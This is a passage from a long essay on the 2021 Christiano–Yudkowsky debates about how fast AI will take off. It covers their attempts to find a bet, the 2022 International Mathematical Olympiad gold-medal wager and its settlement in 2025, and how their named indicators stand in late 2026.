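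Christiano then offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student in mathematics to that of an Olympiad medallist, and to let Yudkowsky bet against his prediction. Yudkowsky worried that once somebody collected the historical times, he would say they were shortening as he had predicted, and Christiano would extend the same trend. He may well have been right, but nobody asked Christiano for his prediction.

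Cotra suggested MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems published earlier that year. Christiano said he would forecast scores by looking at how they rose with model size, then estimating how large a model people would pay to train. Yudkowsky said that if a dataset already had two years of trend, he wouldn't necessarily predict a break. Before betting, he wanted to know that Christiano's forecast wasn't the same as his own default. Another reason came up when the three talked later. Yudkowsky expected benchmark trends to be unusually steady because researchers work directly on raising the scores, even when the scores stop reflecting real ability.

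Yudkowsky didn't claim to know which trend would break. He said that in 2015 he couldn't have picked out Go, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio. Cotra proposed choosing some number of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above the trend for models of their size within two or three years. She thought they could find someone to do the legwork. Yudkowsky agreed "in broad principle" but was pessimistic about settling the terms. He expected trouble defining a break, and he imagined both of them looking up how often trends had broken before and giving the same answer.

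A basket of trends would have suited this disagreement much better than one benchmark. Suppose Christiano gave each of ten independent trends a 10% chance of breaking upward and Yudkowsky gave each a 20% chance. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, he could expect to gain 0.06 bits of credit over Christiano from one trend and 0.64 from all ten. Three or more breaks would be nearly five times as likely on his numbers as on Christiano's. The evidence would be weaker if the trends weren't independent, since a single new technique might break several at once. Still, someone could have listed the trends and asked each man for his probabilities in an afternoon. They never tested the proposal because Yudkowsky predicted that it would fail.

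Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried to bet using options, contracts that pay out if a price moves past some level, but the discussion became confused. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to sell him something similar on AI trends, as cheap insurance against upward breaks. If Christiano expected smooth progress, he should sell it for less than Yudkowsky thought it was worth. Yudkowsky compared this to options on a stock market crash, and the discussion shifted to the stock market. Cotra pointed out that Christiano trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did and had no reason to price options below the market. Christiano said he would probably sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds. That confused Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano was the one expecting explosive growth. Christiano answered that he already had exposure to that growth through his shares. They never returned to AI trends, which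 have no market price.

Yudkowsky repeatedly worried that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future just as a superforecaster would. Christiano tried to turn this into a bet too. He thought he could beat superforecasters at most predictions about machine learning, so he offered to bet against their forecasts if Yudkowsky would adopt them. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the chat, pointed to a Metaculus tournament that already had suitable questions. Yudkowsky was interested but didn't commit, because Christiano knew the field, the superforecasters had been wrong about AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky might disagree with them in the same direction as Christiano. He also didn't want to put effort into learning to beat superforecasters to prove a point. Nobody went through the tournament's questions to look for a disagreement.

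Alexander's readers raised a deeper doubt about any bet on a benchmark. Matthew Barnett pointed out that on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text, OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend. Gwern replied that nobody had been able to predict from those scores where a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. Christiano answered that he would gladly forecast jobs or dollars instead, but that he was sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't name any measure. Both complaints seem fair, because a smooth trend in scores can hide a jump in usefulness, but usefulness has to be measured somehow before it can support either side.

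### The Turing test and changes of architecture

Christiano suggested looking for an AI that passed a competently run Turing test, with skilled judges who had practised a few times, without being economically valuable. Yudkowsky compared their expectations. He thought no AI would pass before the world was ending. Christiano thought none would pass before the first four-year doubling of output, which Yudkowsky didn't expect before the end either. A pass in the near future would therefore have surprised them both, and an onlooker would have learned little from it about which of them to trust.

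An easier version, which they didn't pursue, would have had a judge talk to the AI for an hour and decide only whether it was as smart as a person. Yudkowsky thought something like a GPT-6 might manage this, "but by fooling the humans more than by being smart".

They seemed to disagree more clearly about how AI would improve. Christiano and colleagues discussed whether a language model could reach human level by "stacking more layers", meaning growing larger without any fundamental change in design. Christiano thought it could, perhaps with a change in what the model learns to optimise. Yudkowsky thought it would need at least one big change of architecture, and offered to judge whether any given change was big or small.

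Christiano tested this with five examples:

- Letting the model search a database of earlier text in place of the usual attention mechanism. Yudkowsky called it borderline, and said it would be a big change if the model could use 100 times as much text but not if it could use only three times as much.
- Adding layers that solve an optimisation problem internally. He called this large.
- Reusing a model's internal results from one stretch of text in the next, with the same weights in every layer. He called it small compared with an existing design, Transformer-XL, but said Transformer-XL had itself been a large change.
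- Letting the model take random internal actions and training it on the results. This sounded large to him.
- Splitting the model into specialised parts that handle different inputs, known as mixture of experts. He was tempted to call it small, though he admitted that in a sense it was quite a big departure.

Christiano observed that, by these standards, researchers were already making more than one big change a year, so a big change before GPT-6 was almost certain and neither man would learn anything from it. Yudkowsky replied that big changes are easy to try but that ones that work are much rarer. This expressed his view better, but they couldn't bet on it because only he could apply the distinction, and he didn't want to explain it fully. He had said earlier that day that he wouldn't discuss specific ideas for new architectures, because he didn't want anyone to build the thing he was worried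 about.

### A famous proof and a fourfold saving

Yudkowsky later suggested a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He didn't think a machine proof had much to do with economic growth, so he thought the proof could easily come first. Christiano gave a one-third chance that a machine proof would come before world output grew at a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. With those figures, Yudkowsky's relative weight would have been multiplied by 2.7 if the proof came first, and Christiano's by almost seven if the growth did.

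But Yudkowsky didn't accept the 90%. His confidence was mostly that the growth wouldn't happen, and he gave a proof before the end of the world only a 65% chance if AI took a relatively long time and 40% if it took about five years. Nobody had said who would win if neither event happened. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for some reason unrelated to AI. On 24 September Christiano said that a proof wouldn't be that surprising to him anyway, since there would be plenty of time for one before growth got so high. That took away most of its value as a test. (An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026.)

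They finally found a prediction they disagreed on in a remark Christiano had made about efficiency. He said he would be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and that this would become more surprising as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size than Christiano did.

He asked whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would have counted when it appeared in 2017. Christiano guessed that it probably wouldn't have. Then he looked at the original paper and estimated that transformers had matched earlier translation systems with about 100 times less computing power for English to German and 10 times less for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view. He still forecast that such gains would shrink, and said that if DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab at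 translation by a factor of ten the following year, that would be significant evidence against his view.

Christiano and colleagues then discussed a hypothetical case in which DeepMind releases an excellent translator in 2023 and shows that it matched the previous best system with one-twelfth of the training. Christiano accepted this example but didn't expect anyone to publish such a comparison. Companies train new models to get better results, and they have little reason to spend money reproducing an old result with less training. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether an improvement came from a clever idea or a bigger budget. He would also want to know how many people had been working on the problem, because a leap in a neglected field wouldn't count against him. The chat ended with a promise to follow up. They had found a real difference but still needed a list of fields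 with enough people working in them to count.

### EfficientZero

A test case came within six weeks, when Yudkowsky shared a new paper on 3 November about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said the result, if true, looked like a straight falsification of Christiano's view as applied to current AI. EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Gwern estimated that the older program MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

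Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed completely about what this meant. Christiano thought progress on the test had been roughly fourfold and then twofold over the previous two years, so another fourfold gain was nothing special. Few people had worked on it, and he doubted that DeepMind had tried hard. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new project a 10% to 20% chance of big progress. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he raised something he thought Christiano should have a strong opinion about, Christiano replied that the present was too unlike the future he had in mind.

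This is a reasonable complaint, because Christiano was supplying the exceptions after the result. He did say in advance what would trouble him more, which was a big commercial application that came from a clever insight in a field where few people worked. He also made the good point that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing single events that Christiano had thought 10% likely, unless Yudkowsky gave them a higher probability and lost credit when they didn't happen. If Yudkowsky gave such a leap a 30% chance each year, each leap would triple his weight relative to Christiano's, and each year without one would cut it by about a fifth. After one leap and nine years without one, Christiano would be ahead by more than three to one, though someone who counted only the leap would think Yudkowsky was ahead.

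### Writing down loose expectations

Well before this, Yudkowsky had proposed that he and Christiano give up on well-defined bets for the time being. They would discuss roughly where they thought AI was going over the next three years, and somebody would review the conversation three years later. If one of them gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up, neither would get credit if it came true. Christiano thought this would give them a significant part of the value of betting. He said it would also be revealing if both of them ended up thinking they had been right.

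Cotra wanted a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky thought it was so much work that it wouldn't happen, and that they could always pay somebody to make one from the chat. After Yudkowsky complained that he couldn't forget a figure Christiano had just given, the two began hiding their estimates until both had answered, to keep them independent. This only partly worked. Christiano gave his estimate of $10 trillion for the whole effort to build transformative AI after reading Yudkowsky's text, which mentioned the same figure, though he said he often thought in that range.

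By the end of September they had named a number of events that would make an observer trust one of them more:

| Event | Who named it | Whose view it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI project costs more than $50 billion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, slightly |
| Spending on a project reaches $10 trillion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, perhaps 20 times likelier on his view |
| Ordinary, fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year | Yudkowsky | Christiano's |
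| Tesla gears up to build a factory that can fully copy itself, including its raw materials and chips | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, clearly |
| AI can fully replace programmers, but investment in improving it stays small | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| AI could run automated factories that build factories, but has little economic effect | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| A DeepMind demonstration creates ten times as much value as it cost to develop | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |

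Most of these events have no date, and only one has a number for how strong the evidence would be, a factor of 20, or just over four bits. Yudkowsky noted that he had given Christiano several ways to win, and that none of them had to happen soon for Christiano's view to be right. The absence of a $10 trillion project in 2024 would therefore not be evidence either way. The list is much better than nothing, because each man wrote down events that would count against him. But a reviewer would have to supply most of the probabilities, and could easily choose ones that suited their own side.

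Alexander reports that the Metaculus forecast for Christiano's four-year doubling fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In an informal survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Nothing that either man had predicted happened in the meantime, so these shifts measure how persuasive the arguments were.

### Turner and Bensinger on what the failure means

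The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner later cited the episode as an example of how rarely people will bet on AI risk. Turner wrote that Christiano's attempt to get Yudkowsky to bet had gone "nowhere, or barely anywhere", and that so had Turner's own attempt with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. He gave Christiano a lot of credit for being so ready to bet.

Bensinger thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky. He argued that a destination can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone might know from physics that people will one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets will be able to do in five years. In his view, Christiano was the one claiming to know the path, so the natural bet was for Christiano to list many concrete predictions and for Yudkowsky to bet, at least weakly, against the whole portfolio. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed this and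 couldn't get Christiano to do very much of it.

Turner wasn't persuaded. He replied that Yudkowsky's view either made no testable near-term predictions that differed from the obvious ones, or made only general ones that were hard to bet on. Either way, it didn't seem to constrain what Yudkowsky expected to see. Turner gave no credit for trying to find a bet, since people can easily look as if they are trying. He also disliked a portfolio in which only Christiano took risks while Yudkowsky judged the results by a private standard. He would have preferred written resolution criteria and a score for both men.

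The logs support Bensinger on Yudkowsky's effort to find a bet, but much less on the portfolio of bets. Yudkowsky spent hours searching, proposed the shrinking-time prediction and the Riemann hypothesis, and offered to take every outcome except Christiano's path for Codex. He also asked for a portfolio several times, but said that if Christiano offered such a bet, "I might not take it myself", though other people might be struck by how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was. When Cotra offered to have someone assemble a basket of bets, Yudkowsky explained why he expected it to fail.

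Christiano was also less reluctant to make predictions than Bensinger suggests. He named categories he would forecast, from benchmark scores to wages, and when Yudkowsky asked for specifics in November, he gave them on the spot. His median forecast was that machine translation in 2024 would be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He gave Tesla a one-third chance of full self-driving by then and, if Tesla failed, gave its rival Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of big US cities. Yudkowsky didn't answer with any probabilities. Still, it would have been useful for Christiano to write out a few dozen forecasts like these without waiting for an opponent, as Yudkowsky had asked him to do.

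Bensinger's point about destinations is sound, but it doesn't excuse Yudkowsky from making forecasts. Someone who thinks the path is unpredictable can still say how unpredictable it is. Suppose Christiano gave an 80% chance that Codex's revenue in 2024 would land within a factor of two of his estimate, and Yudkowsky gave it 50%. Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of 1.6 if revenue landed in that range, and Yudkowsky's would rise by a factor of 2.5 if it didn't. Yudkowsky had told Christiano "I don't think I know numbers", but for this bet he would only have to give his probability that revenue would land in the range, not say whether it would be high or low.

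Yudkowsky's view did rule some things out, so Turner goes too far in the other direction if he means that it constrained nothing. On the first evening Christiano described a world in which AI earned trillions of dollars and attracted trillions in investment before anyone built the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could turn out to be wrong about that while people are still alive to see it, but the prediction applied to a later stage than the one he and Christiano were trying to bet on.

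Christiano had asked for less than Turner did. He said it was fine if he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything observable until the end, but then neither of them could claim the better record. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said he had been trying to replace his claim about people like Christiano with one about himself. The new claim was that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning, it seemed to fit the past badly, and he couldn't understand why it implied one thing and not another.

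## The Mathematical Olympiad bet of 2022

Two months after the Discord chats, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question on which they gave clearly different probabilities: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They staked their credibility as forecasters rather than money.

### The Olympiad and its medals

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, first held in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with full proofs. Graders give each proof 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so problems 3 and 6 tend to be the hardest.

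Roughly the top 8% of contestants get gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the cutoffs depend on the students' scores. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because different problems are hard for people and for machines. A fairly weak program could win gold if the students struggle with problems that happen to suit it.

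Researchers had already proposed a version of the contest for machines, the *IMO Grand Challenge*. To win it, an AI would have to earn a gold-medal score with proofs that a computer could check, within the students' time limit and with no partial credit. Its developers would also have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

### How a forecast became a bet

In one of the conversations published in November 2021, Yudkowsky had written that he wouldn't be at all surprised by shocking progress in theorem proving in 2023 and a win in the Grand Challenge in 2024. A commenter pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave a win by 2025 only about an 8% chance, with a median date of 2039, and suggested a bet. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into it before saying how much more. He then noticed the open-source rule, which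 he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and changed his forecast to cover only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

Christiano had competed in the Olympiad. His snap judgement was that AI gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he put the chance at 4%. He then went through the Olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in two. He had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. He wrote that he deserved to lose some points for the 4%, and he raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% as the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, because he felt surer that none would.

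Another reader thought a better bet would be on an easier result that Yudkowsky considered well over 50% likely and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky replied that he would find it very hard to name anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two Olympiad problems, and Christiano wrote up the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The main proposition was that, for at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that Olympiad could win gold at it within the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it one above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

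Christiano wanted a rule for picking the hardest problem before anyone saw the exam. He chose problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

Two readers raised opposite objections. One said the rule could pick a problem that was easy for machines. If problem 6 had been geometry in 2005, the rule would have picked that year's problem 3, which a program with the right tool can prove in one line. The other, a former Olympiad silver medallist, thought gold was much easier for a machine than the hardest problem. In 2015 a program with specialised solvers might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems and had no chance of solving the hardest.

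Christiano estimated a 10% chance that a machine-friendly inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. That alone comes to 5%, so his 4% forecast may have been too low, but he didn't change it.

### What each outcome was worth

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. A gold would then double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of credit. If four Olympiads passed without one, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. This is 0.13 bits, so he would need nearly eight such wins to make up for one loss.

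The formula for expected evidence gives about 0.05 bits on Yudkowsky's figures (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and about 0.04 bits on Christiano's (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1). They would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets like this one to expect a gain of one bit. Both men also thought the uninformative result was the most likely.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to raise his probability above 16%. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim credit for more than a factor of two if an AI won gold, and he wanted a fair reward for himself if none did. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, a gold would have earned him two bits, and no gold would have earned Christiano 0.44 bits. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

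One reader doubted that anyone should give Yudkowsky even the one bit. Neither man had put much work into the question, so the reader would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by only about 1.05 after a gold, which is 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed and moved his advice about doubling to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

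He was more willing to say how a gold would change his own mind. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general.

Raising his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold implies, though he didn't say so, that he considered a gold 2.3 times as likely with a fast takeoff as with a slow one. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, he must have given it about 13% if takeoff was going to be fast and 6% if it was going to be slow. If no AI won gold, his probability of a fast takeoff should have fallen only from 30% to about 28%.

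### Silver in 2024

AI first came close to gold in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported 28 points for a pair of systems, one short of that year's gold cutoff. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean, solved three others. Two mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, scored the proofs.

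Yudkowsky would not have won the bet even if the systems had scored one more point, because they needed up to three days for some solutions. People had also translated the problems into formal language first, but Christiano was willing to allow that. The silver result didn't favor either man's forecast. Christiano had said in 2022 that he considered a bronze or silver much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%, and Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability to compare it with.

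AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and neither system solved problem 3. The rule's exception for algebra turned out to be sensible, though the rule had looked fussy in 2022. Epoch AI found that AlphaProof solved problem 6 through a long and tedious case-by-case analysis but could not solve the two combinatorics problems, which needed more creativity.

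### Gold in 2025

The 2025 Olympiad took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. Within a week, OpenAI and Google had both announced gold-level scores, the first by any AI, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Each company's system solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold.

Google's system was a version of its general model Gemini. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that the system worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded the answers as they would a student's, but they didn't check the system or how Google ran it. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems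 and some general hints about the Olympiad.

OpenAI didn't enter officially, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted. It ran its own test of an experimental model on the problems, without tools or internet access, and hired no official graders. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025).

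The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too simply. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he imagined a team leader who gives students extra days, lets them work together, submits only their best answers, or quietly withdraws if they do badly. A student who might normally miss bronze could reach gold with some of these advantages. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. His warning is a good reason to be careful when ranking the two companies or comparing their results with students' results, but it matters less for the bet, because Christiano had already said which of these advantages he would allow.

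### Settling the bet

Christiano's written forecast was about an AI built before the Olympiad, while Yudkowsky's was about a capability existing by the end of 2025, as shown on past problems that the AI hadn't seen. If a company had finished a model in October 2025 that solved the July problems, Yudkowsky could have claimed a win under his own wording but not under Christiano's.

Traders on Manifold argued over whether a model released after an Olympiad could count. The question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve YES if either party to the bet acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, one trader wanted to test OpenAI's new model o3-mini on the 2024 problems and, if it got gold, ask both parties to settle. Another objected that o3-mini didn't exist before the 2024 Olympiad. Christiano replied that he would now judge only on the 2025 contest.

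Shortly before that contest he posted much more detailed resolution criteria, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) praised as thorough. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems for gold. He added several conditions:

- The system could write formal proofs or ordinary ones, but it had to settle on a single answer to each problem, and an incomplete proof earned nothing.
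- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company wouldn't say how long a system had taken, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had taken longer.
- A company could mark its own proofs if the marking was defensible.
- A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but its system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and choose between them automatically.
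- He would trust that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, provided that the attempt came within a week and nothing clearly suggested otherwise.

Christiano also said he would have forecast 10% instead of 8% if the disputed deadline had let companies attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. A gold would then have given Yudkowsky 0.68 bits instead of 1. Christiano's forecast would have been much higher if an attempt at any past Olympiad at any time had counted. He wouldn't have called it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a late attempt, but said that in that case the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event".

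None of this affected the outcome. Both systems existed in July, and both companies reported keeping to the time limit and announced their results within the week. Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts for some of this, but Christiano's criteria allowed for that.

The open-source rule would have mattered much more. When the results came out, a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) observed that nobody claimed to have met the conditions of the Grand Challenge. The successful models weren't open source, and their proofs weren't in Lean. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had copied the Grand Challenge's rules in full, Christiano would have won the bet even though two AIs reached gold that year. They had avoided this in 2021 by agreeing that it didn't matter whether anyone released the model.

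Manifold resolved its question YES. A reader commented under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky, who won the bet, doesn't appear to have made a public statement about the settlement.

Mowshowitz thought the result wasn't very clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which no AI solved. Christiano's separate 4% claim held up for all four years, but he gets no credit against Yudkowsky for it because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that claim. Yudkowsky won one bit of credit on the only proposition where both men gave a probability.

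Just before the contest, Christiano attributed his mistake to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. He also blamed adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked out the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano had moved from "totally out of reach" to 8% within a week in 2021 without any new AI result, so he thought part of his mistake had little to do with forecasting AI. But he said public progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

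### What other forecasters expected

Christiano did better than most forecasters who left a record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to what happened at the 2025 Olympiad, while the experts gave it 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano.

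On the gold result, Christiano scored about 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters, and Yudkowsky scored about 2.8 bits better than them. The comparison is rough because the tournament used its own wording and its participants had a few more months of news. In 2021, Christiano had offered to bet against superforecasters on machine learning if Yudkowsky would adopt their forecasts. He would have won that bet easily on this question.

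A good forecast about the Olympiad may be only weak evidence of who is right about takeoff. Across all 38 tournament questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-term record didn't hold consistently different views about long-term risks.

Outside the tournament, the median forecast for the year of the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. Most of the change came within about a year of the comment thread. At the time of the thread, Yudkowsky's 16% was still double the Metaculus figure.

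By early 2023 at least one person was willing to bet at even odds. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet between a LessWrong user named Kelvin and Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. The conditions resembled those of a Metaculus question without the open-source rule, and Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. The 2025 results look like a win for Kelvin on those terms.

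This bet is for money, but it is less useful to an onlooker than the unpaid one because, as with Kapor and Kurzweil's wager, its even odds don't show how confident each man was. However, Kelvin said in advance that if he lost, he would conclude that search is much harder in mathematics than in games such as Go, and that superintelligence was further away, even if language models were replacing many jobs.

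### How much the gold showed about AI

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed very little new ability. Its main evidence is a set of difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. He rated the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 at 40 on his scale.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Google's and OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
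| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50 or above. Google had already announced in May that Gemini could solve a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. Solving the five easier problems therefore couldn't show much new, and the sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

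The proofs support the same conclusion. Both models solved problem 3 with the obvious approach of substituting different numbers into the given condition. On problem 1, a person can see in one step that removing a side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. Epoch AI did find real progress in reliability, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

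This is convincing about what people who had followed AI mathematics that spring could learn in July 2025. Yudkowsky still earns his bit, because the bet compares the result with the two bettors' expectations in 2021. Much of the news had arrived before the contest. Shortly before it began, the Manifold price was already 45%, and at that probability Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.4 bits.

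The paper was unusually easy for machines, but this does not help Christiano's case, because his 8% forecast already allowed for that kind of luck. In 2022 he pointed out that an AI would get four tries, that one of the papers would probably be quite easy, and that most of the chance of a gold came from that paper.

### Timelines and takeoff

A better objection is that the bet tested timelines, meaning how soon powerful AI will arrive, more than takeoff. Christiano said much of this himself in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so it couldn't test trend extrapolation. Few people had worked on it, so a sudden jump wouldn't count against his claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. The field also had little economic value, so it couldn't show whether investors would invest heavily in AI before takeoff. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky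 were optimistic about similar methods.

Suppose that people who expect transformative AI by 2035 give an early gold a 25% chance, and people who expect it after 2060 give it 5%, regardless of their views on takeoff speed. A gold would then multiply the odds of the earlier date relative to the later one by five, but it would not help distinguish slow from fast takeoff within either group. As one reader noted in the comments, the bet looked like a test of takeoff largely because Christiano believed in both a slow takeoff and a later date.

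Christiano later also treated a gold medal mainly as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. Commenting in 2023 on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he guessed that going from Olympiad gold to AI that could transform research would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, along with suitable training data. If an AI had won gold that year, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030.

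Christiano had promised to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold. He reasoned that a gold would show that progress depends more on social factors and engineering effort, and less on gradually building larger models. The way the gold was won only partly supports this. OpenAI credited new training techniques, but it also credited giving the model more computing power while it worked on the problems, and the model was a general one. Two rival companies also solved the same five problems in the same week, which fits Christiano's picture of a crowded field fairly well. An update smaller than 20 points therefore seems reasonable.

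Other events would have been better tests than the Olympiad. Yudkowsky commented that he and Christiano turned to the Olympiad only after he had named several events that would favour Christiano, including a four-year doubling of the world economy. Christiano replied that he saw a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Such growth bears directly on takeoff, but they might have had to wait 23 years to settle a bet on it.

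Christiano had also suggested a much quicker side bet in 2021. He thought that if an AI did win gold, it had only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to jump past human level, might say 50%. On those figures, an AI winning gold with five of the six problems solved would have given Christiano 0.68 bits, about two-thirds of what he lost on the gold medal bet.

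In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks at that month's Olympiad, the first by any AI, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The best AI scores from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42 points. This steady rise does not clearly favor Christiano, because different systems produced the scores on papers of uneven difficulty, and Yudkowsky had also said that he expected benchmark scores to rise smoothly.

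## How the indicators named in 2021 stand at the end of 2026

The Olympiad bet mostly tested how soon powerful AI would arrive. In autumn 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also named several observations that bear more directly on takeoff, but they did not bet on them. Five years later the results are mixed. AI companies spend enormous sums and are gradually automating their own research, much as Christiano expected. But AI has become remarkably capable while the world economy grows at its usual rate, which fits Yudkowsky's picture at least as well as Christiano's.

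| Indicator | State by late 2026 | Whose view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Coding revenue starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Far above that path | Partly each man's |
| Nvidia loses its markup and lags behind TSMC | The opposite had happened by the end of 2025 | Neither, though Christiano's forecast was wrong |
| More than $50 billion goes into one AI project | Yes for announced data-centre plans, probably not for any one model | Christiano's, slightly |
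| World output grows 10% in a year | Not by the end of 2025 | Neither so far |
| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before growth reaches a sustained 7% | Yes, if a proof with human help counts | Yudkowsky's, by at most about one bit |
| AI gradually automates AI research | Under way | Christiano's |
| Performance breaks above the trend for a given model size | Unclear | Neither yet |

### Revenue from coding tools

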